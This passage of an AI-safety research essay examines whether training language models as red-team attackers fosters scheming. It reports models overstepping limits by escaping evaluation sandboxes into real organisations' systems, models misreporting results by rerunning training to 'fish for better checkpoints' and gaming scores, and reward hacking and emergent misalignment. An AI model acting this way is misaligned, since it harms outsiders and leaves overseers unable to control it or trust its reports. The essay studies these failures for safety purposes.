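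PAIR and Tree of Attacks, which let an attacker read its failed attempts, averaged about 14% and 15% in this study, worse than 120 independent attempts. OpenAI found the opposite when a much stronger attacker refined its attempts in sequence. A plausible explanation is that a 7-billion-parameter model learns little from reading its own mistakes, and weight updates make up for that. If so, adapting after failure is partly a general ability that attack training did not create.

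Hu and colleagues discarded the added weights after every request, so the attacker never accumulated skill from one request to the next. A developer could keep the weights, and Hu and colleagues suggest extending the method to share what an attacker learns on one request with others.

The column for one attempt is the most relevant to scheming, because a schemer would not normally get 120 chances to fool its developers, with a score after each. Attack training raised this small model's success rate on one attempt from 5.5% to 10.1%, which is a large relative gain but still a low rate. GPT-Red's weights presumably hold much more skill, since it beat GPT-5.5 on hard tasks when both had the same tools. A model with enough computing power might also practise in private on a copy of whatever it meant to fool, as GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine.

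### Whether attack training changes a model's character

The comparison so far has been about ability, but training could also change how a model tends to behave when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

Emergent misalignment is the main reason to suspect this. It occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In 2025, Betley and other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers to about 20% of the test questions, and to 65% when the questions were worded to resemble programming tasks.

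The 2025 experiment included a control that bears directly on red-teaming. The researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class on secure programming. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment. The researchers reasoned that the assistant's behaviour in the original version made sense only if it was malicious, while in the control it was doing what the user wanted.

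Dubiński and colleagues later found an exception to that reassuring result. They trained GPT-4.1 on the legitimate requests and again saw almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But when they worded the questions like the training requests, with a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

Diluting the bad training data with good produced the same pattern. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When told to format its answers as code, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. These results suggest that any test of whether the honesty tasks in GPT-Red's training worked should include questions that look like red-teaming tasks.

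In a related study published in November 2025, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with flawed tests that a model could pass without solving the problem. Exploiting a scoring system this way is called reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to do it also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell by 75% to 90% when the training instructions described the hacking as acceptable, although the models still hacked.

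Ordinary safety training afterwards worked less well. It removed the misalignment in tests that looked like chat, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effects in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and trained the model five times under each condition. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned, while those told during training that hacking was acceptable scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. They cite another replication attempt that found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

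Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model spoke approvingly of hacking, but it ended up more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without seeing the documents. Telling a model something in general evidently does not reliably have the same effect as telling it something about its current task.

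### How far these results apply to red-teaming

None of these experiments trained a model to attack other models. One model gave insecure code to users who trusted it, and the reward hackers cheated the people who set their tasks. A red-teaming attacker deceives its target, but at its developers' request, and it shows them the results. That makes it most like the model that was asked to write insecure code for a class, which behaved well on ordinary questions.

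The training methods also differ. Betley's group fine-tuned on answers written in advance, while the best attackers are trained with reinforcement learning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that misalignment takes substantially more steps to appear under reinforcement learning. This is little reassurance about GPT-Red, because its training was exceptionally long. Emergent misalignment is also much weaker in 7- and 32-billion-parameter models than in GPT-4o, according to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). The small attackers that outside researchers train could therefore seem harmless even when a large attacker would be harmful.

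Making an attacker could still lead to the kind of training that has caused misalignment in two ways. One is removing refusals, which developers often do before any attack training begins. Khursheed and others have found that simple anti-refusal training can itself produce emergent misalignment and an incoherent character, and that training the model in a consistent character reduces the problem. This is the most direct evidence that making an attacker can change a model's character, but it concerns preparing the model rather than the attacking.

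Even developers who skip that step have to overcome the model's refusals somehow. In the curriculum study, some attackers trained with the propensity bound on a single request were still refusing to write attacks when training ended. Those that learned to attack had to stop refusing during training.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied what such a reward does to a model with explicit rules. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82%. Versions they had first trained to follow a written constitution learned more slowly but reached about the same rate. In 92% of these versions' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

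An attacker that starts as a safety-trained model could learn to reason in the same way. That reasoning would usually be right, because authorised testing is an exception. The danger is that the model also learns to find exceptions where there are none.

The other route is reward hacking during the attack training itself. The experiments behind GPT-Red and *Claudini* both produced cases of it. NVIDIA's researchers also saw it when they trained an attacker on one goal with a fixed detector as the judge, but saw little of it when they used many goals and varied criteria. An attacker that cheats its judge is doing what the misaligned models in Anthropic's study did, and being told to attack a target doesn't make that acceptable. A developer worried about an attacker's character should probably worry more about attacks that exploit the scoring than about attacks that actually work on the target.

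### The shared parts and the missing parts

One argument that attack training brings a model close to scheming is that the abilities they share are the difficult ones. Reliably fooling an intelligent opponent takes great skill, and OpenAI used an enormous amount of compute to teach it. A goal is much easier to supply. One sentence in a prompt gives an attacker a goal, and fine-tuning on narrow data has changed how models behave on unrelated subjects. Concealment might not take much more learning either, since the model would use the same skills to predict and mislead a different reader. On this view, developers are building the most difficult part of a schemer, and some accident elsewhere in training could provide the rest.

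The opposing argument is that attack training doesn't teach the abilities that would make a schemer dangerous. A schemer would have to pass up most of its opportunities and behave consistently in situations its developers chose, without learning what they had noticed. In attack training, a model fails often, sees the result and tries again, usually with a new goal each time. Much of the skill that attacking and scheming share also comes with general capability, as the comparison of 22 open models suggested, so a developer who gave up attack training would still have models that were good at misleading people.

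The second argument fits the published set-ups better, and it is also stronger on goals. An attacker's instructions give it a goal for one task, but a schemer would need to keep a goal across tasks without being told to. The models in the emergent misalignment experiments did not clearly have such a goal. Many of them revealed their misalignment in answer to simple questions, which a competent schemer would avoid. Models whose misalignment appears only with certain cues are harder to catch, but the experiments do not show that they hide it on purpose.

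However, the argument depends on features of the training that developers could change. They might reward an attacker for long campaigns, for staying unnoticed by a system that monitors AI models, or for holding back an attack until it would do the most damage. Each would be useful in a realistic test but would also train an ability that attackers now lack, which would make the first argument much stronger.

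### A test of the attackers themselves

No one appears to have published a test of a trained attacker on an evaluation of deception or scheming. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, whose models learned to attack and defend with the same weights. Those models became safer on 14 benchmarks, and attacks on some of them succeeded up to 95% less often. Learning to attack evidently didn't stop them from learning to refuse. But the benchmarks measured harmful answers to users, and the models had trained as defenders all along, so the result doesn't show what attack training does by itself.

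A better experiment would start with one model and produce five versions:

- the model as released;
- the model with its refusals removed and nothing else changed;
- a model trained to attack, with each task described as authorised testing;
- a model with the same attack training but no such description;
- a model with an equal amount of reinforcement learning on a harmless task of the same form, such as finding wordings that help a target solve maths problems.

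The last version is there because any long reinforcement learning might change a model, whatever the task.

Researchers would then measure how well each version schemes when told to, and how often it schemes without being prompted to. *SchemeArena* (2026) already measures the two separately in simulated tasks with tools and files. Its test models include Qwen3-8B, which NVIDIA trained to attack, so a comparison before and after training would be fairly easy to arrange. *Four Bridges* (2026) offers a different kind of test, a game in which some players have private information and models often deceive without being told to.

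The researchers should run each test twice, once in its ordinary wording and once worded like a red-teaming task, in case any misalignment appears only in settings that resemble the attacker's training. Rates of unprompted scheming may be low, and telling a 1% rate from a 3% rate takes roughly 800 independent trials per version of the model. Each version should also be trained several times, because runs differ. The cost need not be high for small models. Burzyński and colleagues spent about $50 on each attacker they trained on a single request and $200 on each they trained on several.

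Comparing the versions would help separate the possible causes. If the attack-trained models schemed better when told to but no more often unprompted, the training would have added skill without changing their inclinations. If unprompted scheming rose only where the tasks lacked an explanation, the likely cause would be framing, which developers can change easily. If the version with its refusals removed schemed just as much, the preparation would be the more likely cause. Finding no rise in scheming in an 8-billion-parameter model would not settle much, because emergent misalignment tends to be weak at that size. OpenAI could run the more informative test on GPT-Red, with GPT-5.5 as the comparison.

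## What the record means for the order in which research is handed over

Developers would like AI systems to do much of the research on making AI safe, but they cannot rule out scheming in the most capable ones. A schemer could do damage in any field, for instance by quietly getting results wrong. In red-teaming or security research, it would also practise defeating safeguards and learn which ones are weak. The sequencing proposal is therefore to have untrusted models do other useful research first, such as writing software, improving training methods or studying how neural networks work internally. They would move on to adversarial research once developers had better reason to trust them, which the earlier research might help provide.

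This works only if the other research is useful enough to do first and developers can tell when a model has become more trustworthy.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, described a "behaviorist genie" on the website Arbital in the 2010s. This would be an AI that understands physical objects and technology but does not model human minds in more detail than it needs to. He thought this restriction might prevent several problems at once, including the AI manipulating the people who operate it.

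OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set out a plan to train AI systems to do alignment research. The company expected narrower systems with human-level ability in the relevant fields to be enough, and to be easier to align than general-purpose systems or systems much smarter than people. It also admitted that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

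In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith hoped for a "sweet spot" in which models are capable enough to help a lot with safety but not yet able to overpower the people using them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he separated empirical research, which people can check much as they check other science, from conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate. He suggested that automating empirical research first could help with the rest.

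The proposal to put red-teaming last does not come from any of these texts. The proposal sorts research by what a hostile model could learn from it. Yudkowsky restricts what an AI may think about, and OpenAI's argument is about how broad an AI's abilities need to be. Carlsmith distinguishes work by how easily people can check it, and by that standard red-teaming would come early, because it is usually easier to tell whether an attack worked than whether a theory is right.

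### What models were doing each year

The order in which developers delegated the work is easiest to see when compared with models' general abilities at the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures these abilities with a time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

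| Year | Red-teaming jobs that models had taken on | Time horizon of leading models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Writing test questions; classifiers judged the replies | About 2 minutes (estimate) |
| 2023 | Revising attacks that had failed | About 6 minutes (estimate) |
| 2024 | Choosing among known techniques, proposing goals of kinds that people had specified, writing success criteria | About 20 minutes (estimate) |
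| 2025 | Planning attacks over a whole conversation, turning published attacks into code | 1 hour in March; 4 hours 50 minutes by the end of the year |
| 2026 | Designing attack algorithms and search procedures, finding at least one new class of attack | About 12 hours early in the year; up to 27 hours in November |

The first three horizons are rough estimates that assume the horizon doubled every seven months until it reached an hour in March 2025. That rate fits the long-run trend described in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's review of their own predictions. The figure for the end of 2025 is METR's for Claude Opus 4.5. David Rein of METR explains that figure in the AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The 12-hour figure is for Claude Opus 4.6. The forecaster warns against taking it literally because METR had few very long tasks and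 had often guessed how long people would need for them.

METR replaced many of those tasks in the autumn. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The trend is better established than any entry in the table. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the November figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

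Models were writing useful attacks when they could do almost no other research. In 2022 a leading model could complete tasks of only a few minutes, but DeepMind was already using a model to generate half a million test questions. An unreliable attacker was still useful because failed attempts did no harm.

### What other research models can do

By late 2026 models were also doing a great deal of other research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this estimate closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the estimate suggests that the proposal's first condition holds, and that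 a developer could keep models out of red-teaming and still have plenty of valuable work for them.

Models were much less useful where success was hard to define. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation means deciding which behaviour matters and how to recognise it, which is very close to choosing goals for a red team. People have kept most of that job, and METR's result suggests they kept it because models did it badly, which would explain the choice without a policy of caution.

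Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each, without internet access, to improve on a strong existing method for the later stages of training. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

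Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it also made training much slower, and correcting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the human paper, yet they did not match the human method's gain either, so the models also had trouble carrying out a known idea.

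Both original models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one came out well by chance. Fable 5's notes say it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The agent in *Claudini* had done much the same when it searched for lucky random starting points. This kind of cheating evidently also happens outside adversarial work, so a developer who delegated only other research would still have to check it carefully.

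*Claudini*'s agents beat the published algorithms for attacking models, while Epoch AI's agents could not match one published method for training them. The comparison is loose, because *Claudini*'s agents could build on 33 earlier algorithms and test a new one quickly, whereas a training experiment takes far longer. Those differences also partly explain the results, since attack research gives quick, clear feedback that lets agents make progress by trial and error. The sequencing proposal would hold back a kind of research that models are already relatively good at.

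Alignment research can also be arranged to give quick feedback. Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world* describes how Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of getting a weak model to teach a stronger one. On a scale where 0 is no improvement and 1 is the stronger model's full potential, human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude copies reached 0.97 in five more days. But they worked on models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the effect disappeared when Anthropic tried the best method on a production model. The copies had also repeatedly tried to game the score. Anyone who wants other research to come first should expect some results that are excellent by the chosen measure but not yet useful.

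### Whether it is too late to wait

One objection to the proposal is that developers have already abandoned the delay it calls for. OpenAI trained GPT-Red from its best model of the time, and Anthropic's automated attacker runs on Claude. If the leading companies are unlikely to change this, advice about what to delegate last may come too late.

Most of the history does not count against the proposal, though. The proposal concerns untrusted models, and nobody needed to worry that Gopher or the small open models used in PAIR and Tree of Attacks were competent schemers. The clear departures from it came in 2026, when companies used their most capable general models for red-teaming. Developers also make the decision again with each new model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to attack, but it can still choose not to do the same with a successor that it has more reason to fear.

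Their actions since then do not suggest much hesitation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company has unreleased models try to escape its sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which it tests AI, so that it can repair the weaknesses they find. The company also asks outside evaluators to do this, with close human supervision and no internet access, before they run a cybersecurity test. Escaping containment is about the clearest example of a skill that the proposal would have an untrusted model learn last. But Anthropic's reason for wanting the test is easy to understand, because a sandbox may have weaknesses that only a capable model would find.

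The objection defeats a proposal to keep all red-teaming away from models until they are trusted, but it doesn't settle whether developers should withhold the kinds they haven't yet delegated, such as long campaigns against their own oversight.

### Whether the skill would arrive anyway

Panfilov and colleagues found that attack skill rises with general capability. If that holds, holding back attack training may only delay when an ordinary model can attack as well as a specially trained one does now. GPT-5.5, without any attack training, already matched human testers in one of OpenAI's tests.

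A postponement could still be valuable if developers used the time to improve their safeguards and their tests of whether a model can be trusted. Attack training also adds skill that general capability had not yet provided, since GPT-Red kept solving tasks after GPT-5.5 had stalled. It is uncertain how much of this skill would help a scheming model, because published attack training teaches a model to mislead a target but not to hide from overseers or wait for a good moment to act.

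A better reply is that a model gains information from red-teaming as well as skill. A model that attacks a company's classifiers learns which attacks get through, and sometimes sees the classifiers' scores. It would not know this from general ability alone. For a scheming model, knowing which safeguards fail might be more useful than being slightly better at persuasion.

Developers have some control over which models get this information. A model normally keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the findings reach other models only if developers train them on the records or leave the records in files they can read. Keeping the records from other models would be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the research, but it would not help against a model that misused the information in the same session that it learned it.

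### Separate attackers and containment

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its released models, which suggests a compromise. A specialist model could do the adversarial work, and the models used for everything else would never be trained to do it.

Separation controls who can use the attacker, but it can fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a line of Claude models that Anthropic restricts to selected users. Separation also does not control what the attacker does while it is working. A series of incidents in 2026 showed how a model's actions during a task can go wrong, although these involved general-purpose models in cybersecurity tests, not models specialised in attacking other models.

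On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and found no others as serious in a search of about 481 million transcripts.

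All the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides a piece of information on another machine and the model has to break in and find it. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. The models ran without the classifiers that protect released products, but they had their normal safety training and were not helpful-only models.

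### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic first described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The models' reasoning had described their targets as part of the exercise, and the company largely accepted this. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that reading. It concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

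The evidence was strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points partway through its run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

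The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. When researchers added clues that it wasn't, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model had stopped on its own after recognising a real target, and in July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign about newer models. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model usually carried on, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

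The models were doing what someone had asked and disregarding signs that they should stop. None of this was scheming, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. In an attacker model, carrying on despite such signs is a more immediate danger than a secret goal, because the model's task is already to break into things.

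The Next Web instead regards the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not four independent model failures, because one partner had built all four environments. Both diagnoses have some merit. The misconfiguration explains why the models could reach real systems, and without it nobody would have been harmed. But it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 disregarded so much evidence, and OpenAI's models got out without any such misconfiguration.

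Anthropic also looked for a cause in training. It found no single cause, but suspects that flawed training tasks contributed, especially those a model could complete only by cheating. When it trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on such tasks, the model carried out the Hugging Face attack in 38% of runs of a simplified simulation, while eight production models never did. Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on tasks that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle, but released a version trained without them because its staff found it more usable, a decision it now considers a mistake.

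### What good behaviour elsewhere shows

Anthropic then built simulated tests to compare its models. One reproduced the broken capture-the-flag exercise, with no solution inside the permitted area. Another gave the models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

| Model | Capture-the-flag: runs with a severely harmful action | Ordinary tasks: runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
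|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The right-hand column is a problem for a proposal that divides research by field. Most of the models tried to cross a boundary in a good share of the runs where they were not told to attack anything, so excluding such a model from security work would not have kept it in its sandbox.

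The last row counts against the proposal, which relies on developers learning from a model's behaviour in other work as they go. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in ordinary tasks, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the simulated attack exercises. A developer who had watched it only in ordinary research would have been far too optimistic about how it would behave in those exercises. Good behaviour in other work is therefore weak evidence that a model is ready for adversarial work.

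These percentages probably exaggerate the danger. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often real tasks resemble the test. In the capture-the-flag exercise, every model that did severe harm had concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Those models were right, because the exercise was a simulation, but Mythos 5 had concluded the same thing while on the real internet.

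The incidents also make it harder to say when a model has earned trust. Anthropic did not find misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release, and it has since added the new scenarios to them. In February, it had written in its safety roadmap that its alignment assessments and monitoring were good enough to support the case that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, though not negligible. That may well have been true, and the incidents were not sabotage. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. Until tests predict behaviour better, developers cannot use a rule of waiting for better reason to trust a model to decide when to stop waiting.

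Anthropic mostly changed the conditions under which models do this work. It paused cybersecurity tests, strengthened its sandboxes and installed monitors that stop a run when a model tries to break out. Its guidance now requires outside evaluators to say which targets are permitted, phrase limits as instructions rather than claims about the environment, and check that the exercise can be solved. Anthropic also observes that cybersecurity tests favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, even a rare failure becomes likely. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 runs is 63%.

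The incidents show that separate weights are not enough, since an attacker kept strictly inside a company can still harm outsiders if its environment has a way out. They don't show that a developer can't contain adversarial work. The failures involved one layer of protection that people had not checked, and Anthropic found that several of its existing safeguards would have blocked most or all of the attacks had they been switched on.

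### Falling behind outside attackers

People who want to misuse a model can already use any strong open model to attack it, whether or not its developer trusts an AI to do red-teaming. If developers relied on human red-teamers alone, they would miss many weaknesses, as Anthropic's bounty participants missed jailbreaks that its automated attacker found.

Developers have better access to their own models than outsiders do, so they may not need an attacker as capable as the one they fear. They can also limit what a successful attacker can do, for example by investigating suspicious accounts. Both make delay less harmful but probably not harmless, since Anthropic's automated attacker usually did better with a stronger model.

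This is a strong reason to delegate red-teaming when developers are worried about misuse by outsiders, but a much weaker one when they are worried about the model itself. Suppose a company wants to know whether its most capable model could mislead the staff and software that monitor it. Outsiders don't operate inside that system, so the company has no outside attacker to keep up with. A model that helps with the research also learns how its monitors could be misled, which is what a schemer in its position would most want to know.

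Someone still has to do that research, since its results are part of what would justify trusting the model. People could do it with the help of older models, though they would miss some weaknesses that a stronger model would find. The reasons for delay therefore favour an order that depends on whose defences the model would study over one that treats all red-teaming alike. A developer could let an untrusted model attack products on behalf of their users, but wait to give it research on how the developer oversees it. Some classifiers and sandboxes are used both to protect users and to oversee the model, so the developer would have to decide case by case.

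### Ways to limit what an attacker learns or can do

Developers have several options between handing over adversarial work completely and withholding it. They limit different things, and most of them can be combined.

Training the attacker as a separate model keeps the skill it learns out of the models that do other research. This only works for an attacker that has special training, which Anthropic's apparently lacks. The separation is also incomplete if the attacks are used to train production models, as GPT-Red's were. Those models learn to resist the attacks, but they also see many examples of them. Developers could measure whether this makes them better attackers by testing each production model as an attacker before and after that training.

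**Weaker or older attackers** come closest to meeting the proposal's requirements, because developers have less reason to fear that such a model is scheming competently. But they also find fewer successful attacks. On the median line fitted by Panfilov and colleagues, an attacker that scores 70% on the exam succeeds on about 15% of requests against a target that scores 80%, half the rate of an attacker that matches the target's score. A developer can make up some of the difference with more attempts, better search procedures and access to the target's internals. However, the line covers only known methods, so it can't be used to predict whether an older model would think of a new kind of attack.

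**Narrow tasks** limit what an attacking model can find out. For example, a model could write attacks for one goal without seeing the other safeguards or the results of other sessions. NVIDIA's attacker improved a lot at causing the kinds of failure it had practised and only a little at causing others. That makes it less useful as a general red-teaming tool, but it helps when the aim is to limit what the attacker can do.

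A narrow goal does not by itself limit how a model pursues it. The capture-the-flag exercises each asked for a single piece of information, but the runs that ended in break-ins at real organisations lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. Nobody had told the models which systems were off limits. Constraining a model also requires limits on time, access and permitted methods, and these make the task a less realistic test of a determined attacker.

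Removing attack material from training is meant to prevent the skill from developing at all. It might fail, because a model could still learn much of the skill from general training in programming and reasoning, or from attack material the filter missed.

Filtering training data would probably do less to keep a model from manipulating other language models than to keep it from hacking. Hacking requires some specialised knowledge that a developer can try to identify and remove. Attacks on language models often rely on flattery, false authority and made-up stories, which appear throughout ordinary writing, so a model could still invent jailbreaks after a developer had removed the papers and forum posts about them. Removing records of the developer's own red-teaming would be easier and probably more useful, because a model can't infer from general knowledge which of its developer's safeguards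 have failed.
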